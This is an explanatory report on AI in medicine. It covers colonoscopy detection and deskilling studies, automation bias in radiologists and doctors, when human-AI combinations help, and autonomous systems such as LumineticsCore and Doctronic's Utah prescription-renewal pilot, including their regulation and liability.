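During a colonoscopy, AI can highlight possible growths on the live video, and the endoscopist decides whether to remove them. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

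In a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials, cited in the review *Colorectal Cancer*, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% and cut the adenoma miss rate by 55%. The benefit is smaller where endoscopists are already good. In the trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, AI did not clearly raise the detection rate, and most of the extra adenomas were tiny.

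One downside of finding more growths is that endoscopists using AI remove 11% to 39% more growths that could never have become cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to the same review. The evidence linking higher detection to less cancer comes from comparing endoscopists, and those who find more adenomas unaided may also be more careful in other ways.

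### The Polish deskilling study

Advice could make people worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, colonoscopies were done with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

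Detection fell from 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

There are other possible explanations:

- **Different patients:** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The reason for the procedure was unknown for 37% of patients.
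- **More work:** The centres did almost twice as many of these procedures in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795. The endoscopists may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.
- **Regression to the mean:** The centre with the highest rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall. An unusually high rate tends to come down by itself.

The results with AI switched on also give a reason for doubt. If AI raises detection by a fifth, as in the trials, endoscopists with undiminished skill and similar patients should have gone from 28.4% to about 34%. The actual rate with AI was 25.3%. Detection was therefore lower than expected both with and without AI, which could be because the new patients had fewer adenomas or because endoscopists had become less attentive in general. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change, so the decline was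 mainly in less dangerous growths.

If the deskilling is real, trials that found a benefit from AI may have exaggerated it. The endoscopists in those trials often alternated between working with and without AI, so using it could have made their results worse on the days they worked without it.

### Later studies of unaided skill

In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

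| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped only the less experienced group. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the 31% fall in the odds in Poland.

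The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. Ong and colleagues describe the Polish result as what happened after AI was removed, but only the Norwegian study tested that. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade when people stop using AI. In that case, the Polish endoscopists had become less attentive but had not lost their skill. The lapse in attention would still matter for patients examined on days without AI.

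Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which endoscopists' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. But the endoscopists gained experience over those three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. We can't learn much from either study about people who learn with AI from the start and may never acquire the skill, since even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study.

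### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, can be strong in experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were. They believed an AI was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

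An AI adviser can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment, ten British mammogram readers found 71% of a set of cancers without AI and 39% with an AI that failed to mark those cancers.

Both experiments used far more errors than a working system would make, so they show that the bias exists but not how much harm it does in practice. Advice can be worth having despite a strong bias. Suppose an AI misses 10 of 100 cancers, and the reader's detection of those 10 falls from 71% to 39%. The reader then misses about three more cancers. If the AI's marks raise detection of the other 90 from 80% to 90%, the reader finds nine more.

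Designers can limit the bias by making people commit to a judgement before they see the advice, as MASAI did with its marks and PRAIM with its safety net. But both systems showed an overall rating at the start. In PRAIM, radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag. Some of that difference is sensible, since the tagged images were easier, but a radiologist who looks quickly is also less likely to notice a cancer the AI has missed.

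### When two are better than one

Mammography trials usually compare radiologists who use AI with radiologists who don't. Few include a group in which the AI decides alone, so most can't show whether the radiologist improves on the AI. A person and an AI together can outperform each working alone only if they make different mistakes and the person is good at judging which of them is right when they disagree.

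Suppose a question has two possible answers, so whenever the doctor and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and s the share in which the doctor finally chooses the right answer. If the doctor never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the pair beats the AI alone only if s is greater than a, and beats the unaided doctor only if s is greater than 1 − a.

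Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, the doctor alone would be right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 720 cases and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in the other 260, where the AI is right 180 times and the doctor 80.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 800 |
| Overrules it 150 times, 60 of them rightly | 870 |
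| Always follows it | 900 |
| Overrules it 60 times, 45 of them rightly | 930 |
| Always chooses correctly | 980 |

The doctor who overrules the AI 150 times does better than without it and fixes 60 of its mistakes, but also turns 90 right answers into wrong ones. Patients would be better off if this doctor always followed the AI. The doctor who overrules it 60 times improves on it, because three out of four of those decisions are right. In medicine, the two kinds of mistake also differ in how much harm they do. Even if a radiologist is usually wrong when overruling an AI's "normal", doing so may still be justified if a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

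*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who know more about a task can more easily tell when the AI is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become better than people at more tasks, which is the situation in which combining the two tended to lower performance.

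### Doctors with language models

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues shows the same pattern. Fifty American doctors worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts, or rejected correct suggestions that went against their first impression, but Sánchez points out that the trial did not test either explanation. It used only six cases, and whoever wrote them up had already done some of the doctor's work by picking out the relevant facts.

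A second trial was more favourable. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases that tested decisions about patient care more than diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the trial provided no evidence that adding a doctor improved on the model's decisions.

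Other researchers have planted mistakes in the advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Half of the doctors got suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases. They reasoned less accurately than the others, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI and were free to ignore the model. Because every doctor had taken the course and received suggestions, the trial doesn't show whether the course helped or whether the flawed advice was worse than none. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage whether doctors thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

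Doctors can also trust a model too little, as the clinicians in Nairobi did when they disregarded sound warnings from AI Consult. Telling doctors to be more sceptical in general would make them less likely to follow wrong advice, but they would also ignore more good advice. They would benefit from a better way to tell which advice is right.

Sánchez suggests that AI advice is easier to check when it concerns images. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this idea, but it is consistent with the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, in which health workers were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing a model's good treatment advice from its bad advice.

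## Medical decisions made without a clinician

A few medical systems already decide routine cases without a clinician reviewing them. The best evidence comes from screening for diabetic eye disease, where the main benefit is that more patients get examined. The evidence on prescription renewal is much weaker, because doctors were still approving every prescription when Utah published results from its first pilot.

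### Operating limits

Each of the four systems in this table has narrow limits. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports on chest X-rays. The companies Doctronic and Legion renew prescriptions in Utah.

| System | What it decides | What it does not handle | Where those cases go |
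|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Whether an adult with diabetes needs an eye specialist or another test in a year | People with known retinopathy or lasting vision loss, and unreadable photographs | An eye specialist |
| ChestLink | That a chest X-ray is normal | Any X-ray that may show an abnormality | A radiologist |
| Doctronic | Whether to renew one of about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days | New prescriptions, changes of dose, controlled drugs and injections | A doctor, if a renewal is complicated |
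| Legion | Whether to renew a psychiatric drug, such as an antidepressant | Benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, and patients who are pregnant, manic or suicidal | A clinician |

Passing a case to a clinician is the medical equivalent of a driverless taxi pulling over. Referral is a safer default than withholding treatment, but it works only if a clinician can see the patient soon enough.

### Diabetic eye disease

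The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised LumineticsCore in 2018. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures. For comparison, a specialist centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The system detected 87% of the people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

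If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would miss about 26 of them and send about 72 patients without it to a specialist. Retinopathy usually worsens slowly, so another test a year later may catch a case the first one missed. But if the system missed the disease because of something unusual about the eye, it may miss it again.

Many people with diabetes never get the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend. The ACCESS trial (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 164 patients between 8 and 21 years old to either an AI eye examination during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referred group within six months. The AI gave 25 people an abnormal result, and 16 of them then saw a specialist.

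These figures show how a less accurate examination can find more disease if more patients are examined. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy. If 22 see a specialist who never makes a mistake, 22 get a diagnosis. If all 100 have an AI examination that detects 87% of cases, and 64% of the patients with detected disease go to a specialist, about 56 get a diagnosis. The 87% comes from adults. The advantage would also be smaller at a clinic whose patients already keep their eye appointments.

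The number of people using these systems has grown slowly. Roughly 38 million Americans have diabetes, but Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found about 15,000 claims for AI retinopathy screening by mid-2023.

### Chest X-rays and mammograms

ChestLink received European approval in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, using the judgement of specialist chest radiologists as the standard. ChestLink would have cleared 130 X-rays, 10 of which were abnormal.

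ChestLink missed fewer than 1% of the 1,100 patients who had an abnormality, although it was wrong about one in every 13 X-rays it cleared. The radiologists' original reports had missed 28% of these patients, though the radiologists may have left out some findings as unimportant. The software would have spared radiologists only 8.5% of the X-rays. The study used old images, so it could not show how using the software would have affected patients.

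Letting AI clear mammograms alone would save much more work. In MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and American rules require a qualified doctor to interpret each one. PRAIM's results suggest that if nobody had read the mammograms its AI tagged as normal, 1,885 women would have avoided a false alarm and 20 would have left with an undetected cancer.

Some of those 20 cancers might never have become dangerous. The count leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. A screening programme could reasonably accept this trade if the radiologists used the time saved to find more than 20 other cancers, but PRAIM did not test that.

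### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", which lets state officials suspend particular rules for a company while they monitor its product. The terms for Doctronic, whose service opened in January 2026, appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A renewal works as follows:

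1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks a national pharmacy database. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. A chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. The software either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

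Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a doctor themselves.

The agreement reduces human review in stages. A doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

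Doctronic's first stage is supervised automation, like a driverless prototype with a test driver at the wheel. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company was still in that stage seven months after launch. It also says that doctors would check only 10% of cases in the second stage, which is looser than what the agreement describes.

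### Results so far

In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor to review these wanted more information in about six cases, and a second doctor agreed that the renewal was not yet appropriate in about two. The AI passed the other 28 to a doctor, which reviewers thought was overly cautious in about nine cases.

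At least one doctor therefore supported 97% of Doctronic's recommended renewals. That figure is generous, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, and might have objected to some of the renewals the first approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they relied on the information the AI had collected, so they could not easily notice a symptom it had failed to ask about.

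The state has since started an independent evaluation. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests some of the disagreement with the AI reflects ordinary differences of opinion among doctors.

Utah set a stricter standard for Legion. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first reviewer and its 97% figure are both below these thresholds.

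Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This involves the same trade-off as setting the threshold for automatic braking. A system that makes fewer unnecessary referrals will probably also approve more renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit. We can infer little from the safety record about how safe the AI is on its own, because a doctor had approved every prescription.

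### The missing medical record

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot program. It had learned of Doctronic's service only after the launch, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because doctors were still reviewing each decision, and noted that the state could change or cancel the program if safety benchmarks were not met. The two sides have since formed a working group.

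Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the example of blood thinners, which Doctronic can renew and which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Smith said patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has collected but not their recent test results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. The chatbot can ask about these, but patients may not know the answers or think to mention them.

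The office argues in its defence that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors approve many requests from a queue with little review, telehealth doctors often lack the patient's earlier records, and Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Ordinary practice is a fair benchmark, and Waymo similarly compares its taxis with actual drivers rather than ideal ones. But the memo concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person, and that up-to-date records matter most in long-term illness.

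The office decided against requiring access to medical records. It recommended that Doctronic offer either to retrieve the patient's records or to arrange a free video appointment, and note the reason if the patient declines both. It argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. Yet in the same memo it proposed requiring recent blood tests for three blood thinners and a diuretic on that list, adding screening questions about bleeding, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

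Access is the strongest argument for the pilot. According to estimates cited in the memo, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and failing to take prescribed medicines contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost. The pilot will prevent few of these deaths if most of its users could have called their own doctor instead, and the state does not yet know how many could.

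### First prescriptions, other states and the FDA

Utah has since begun testing AI-issued initial prescriptions as well as renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla Health's app, which prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults. The app chooses from approved treatments using photographs of the face and answers to set questions, and it does not cover severe acne. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.

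Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears.

A US House bill from January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would go further by letting AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains.

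The FDA's position is still unclear. Doctronic treats its service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while the FDA oversees software that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, but it has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency asked for comments in August 2026 on how to regulate generative AI. A state waiver cannot suspend federal law, so the FDA could still decide that these services need its approval.

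### The case for dividing cases

Doctors who see an AI's opinion on every case often do no better than the AI alone. In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Harvard medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol therefore argue for giving radiologists and AI separate roles. One of their proposals is to let the AI handle some cases alone and leave the rest to a radiologist. Topol supports this even though he thinks it unproven that AI alone generally provides better care than doctors who use it.

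The case for dividing the work depends on four premises:

1. **Clinicians use AI's opinions poorly.** In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), seeing an AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. MASAI is evidence against this premise, since its radiologists found more cancers with AI.
2. **AI is at least as accurate as clinicians on some cases.** The Danish X-ray study supports this for normal images, although software that clears only 8.5% of X-rays leaves nearly all the work to radiologists.
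3. **The system can identify those cases in advance.** This is the hardest premise to establish, because the AI usually has to judge its own reliability.
4. **Clinicians do at least as well on the remaining cases.** In a trial at an eye hospital in Bangladesh (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2023), specialists saw about 40% more patients per hour when AI screened people with diabetes first and sent home those it cleared. The trial measured how many patients they saw and not whether those patients' sight improved.

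If the premises hold, dividing cases between the AI and the clinician can help even when the AI is worse overall. In this invented example, the AI makes more mistakes than the clinician across all 10,000 cases but fewer on the 6,000 it rates as clear.

| Who decides | Errors in 6,000 clear cases | Errors in 4,000 harder cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides all | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| AI decides all | 30 | 570 | 600 |
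| AI takes the clear cases, clinician the rest | 30 | 340 | 370 |

The clinician also has 60% fewer cases to read. But the advantage disappears if the AI rates just 30 additional dangerous cases as clear.

Such mistakes are most likely with unusual patients. An AI whose training data included nothing like a rare disease may confidently mistake it for a common one. A system built to detect one disease can also be right about that disease and miss others. LumineticsCore checks only for diabetic retinopathy, while a specialist examining the same eye might notice glaucoma.

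Accuracy can also drift after approval, for instance when a clinic buys a new camera or starts treating a different population. Nobody will notice unless someone checks the cleared cases. Random audits help, but they need to be large. Suppose an AI clears 20,000 patients a year and its misses double from 1 to 2 per 1,000. A 5% audit would find about two misses instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

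Follow-up would provide another check, but a patient whose disease the AI missed may go to a different hospital years later, and the company may never hear of it. Dividing cases therefore works best when doctors will soon test for the condition again, or when a cancer registry can link later diagnoses to earlier images.

These objections matter more in a breast screening programme where two radiologists already read every mammogram than where the alternative is no care at all. An AI that misses some retinopathy is much better than no eye examination.

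### Proof of safety compared with driving

No autonomous medical system has a public rate of harm per case comparable to the crash rate per mile that Waymo publishes. LumineticsCore had to pass a trial before it could be sold, a stricter entry requirement than many driverless cars have faced. But the trial measured how often the system was right, not how many patients lost their sight. The FDA publishes reports of harm from medical devices, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many times doctors used each device.

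Utah could come closer, because its agreement requires Doctronic to report each month how many renewals the AI accepts and refuses, along with complaints and any harm the company learns of. Publishing these figures would show both the reported harms and the number of cases. But these harms are harder to detect than a crash, which is obvious immediately. If a patient bleeds weeks after a renewal, the hospital may not know that AI approved it.

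The planned patient numbers are also small. If the AI handled 1,000 patients alone and seriously harmed none, that would show with 95% confidence only that its rate of serious harm was below about 1 in 330. A rate near that limit would be alarming for routine refills. Utah also lacks the human benchmark that made Waymo's record informative, because nobody has a good figure for how often ordinary renewals cause serious harm.

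Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The only publication on Doctronic's technology at that time was a company study of 500 telehealth consultations, which tested diagnosis rather than refills. Utah's gradual removal of human review is a reasonable way to collect the missing evidence, provided the state waits for that evidence before moving to the next stage.

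### Who is liable

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but no doctor decides on a fully automated renewal. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company takes on the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought the question before them.

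Utah's agreement protects Doctronic from certain penalties for practising without a licence, and it protects doctors whose only role is to be the named prescriber on an AI renewal from professional discipline. The agreement does not limit a harmed patient's right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The slides for the licensing board list changes to the terms "to clarify liability". Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

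The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' group in the United States, has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. The maker of LumineticsCore does both. Accepting liability gives the company a reason to keep the product's operating limits narrow, and it protects the clinic that relies on a result no clinician has checked.

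Even then, a patient may struggle to prove a claim. A malpractice case usually compares a doctor's conduct with what a competent doctor would have done, and courts have no such standard for software. The patient could instead argue that the software was a defective product, but American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. A European Union directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 does treat it as one. Patients there will not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm. If a system working as designed misses 13% of cases, a single missed diagnosis may not be enough to show a defect.
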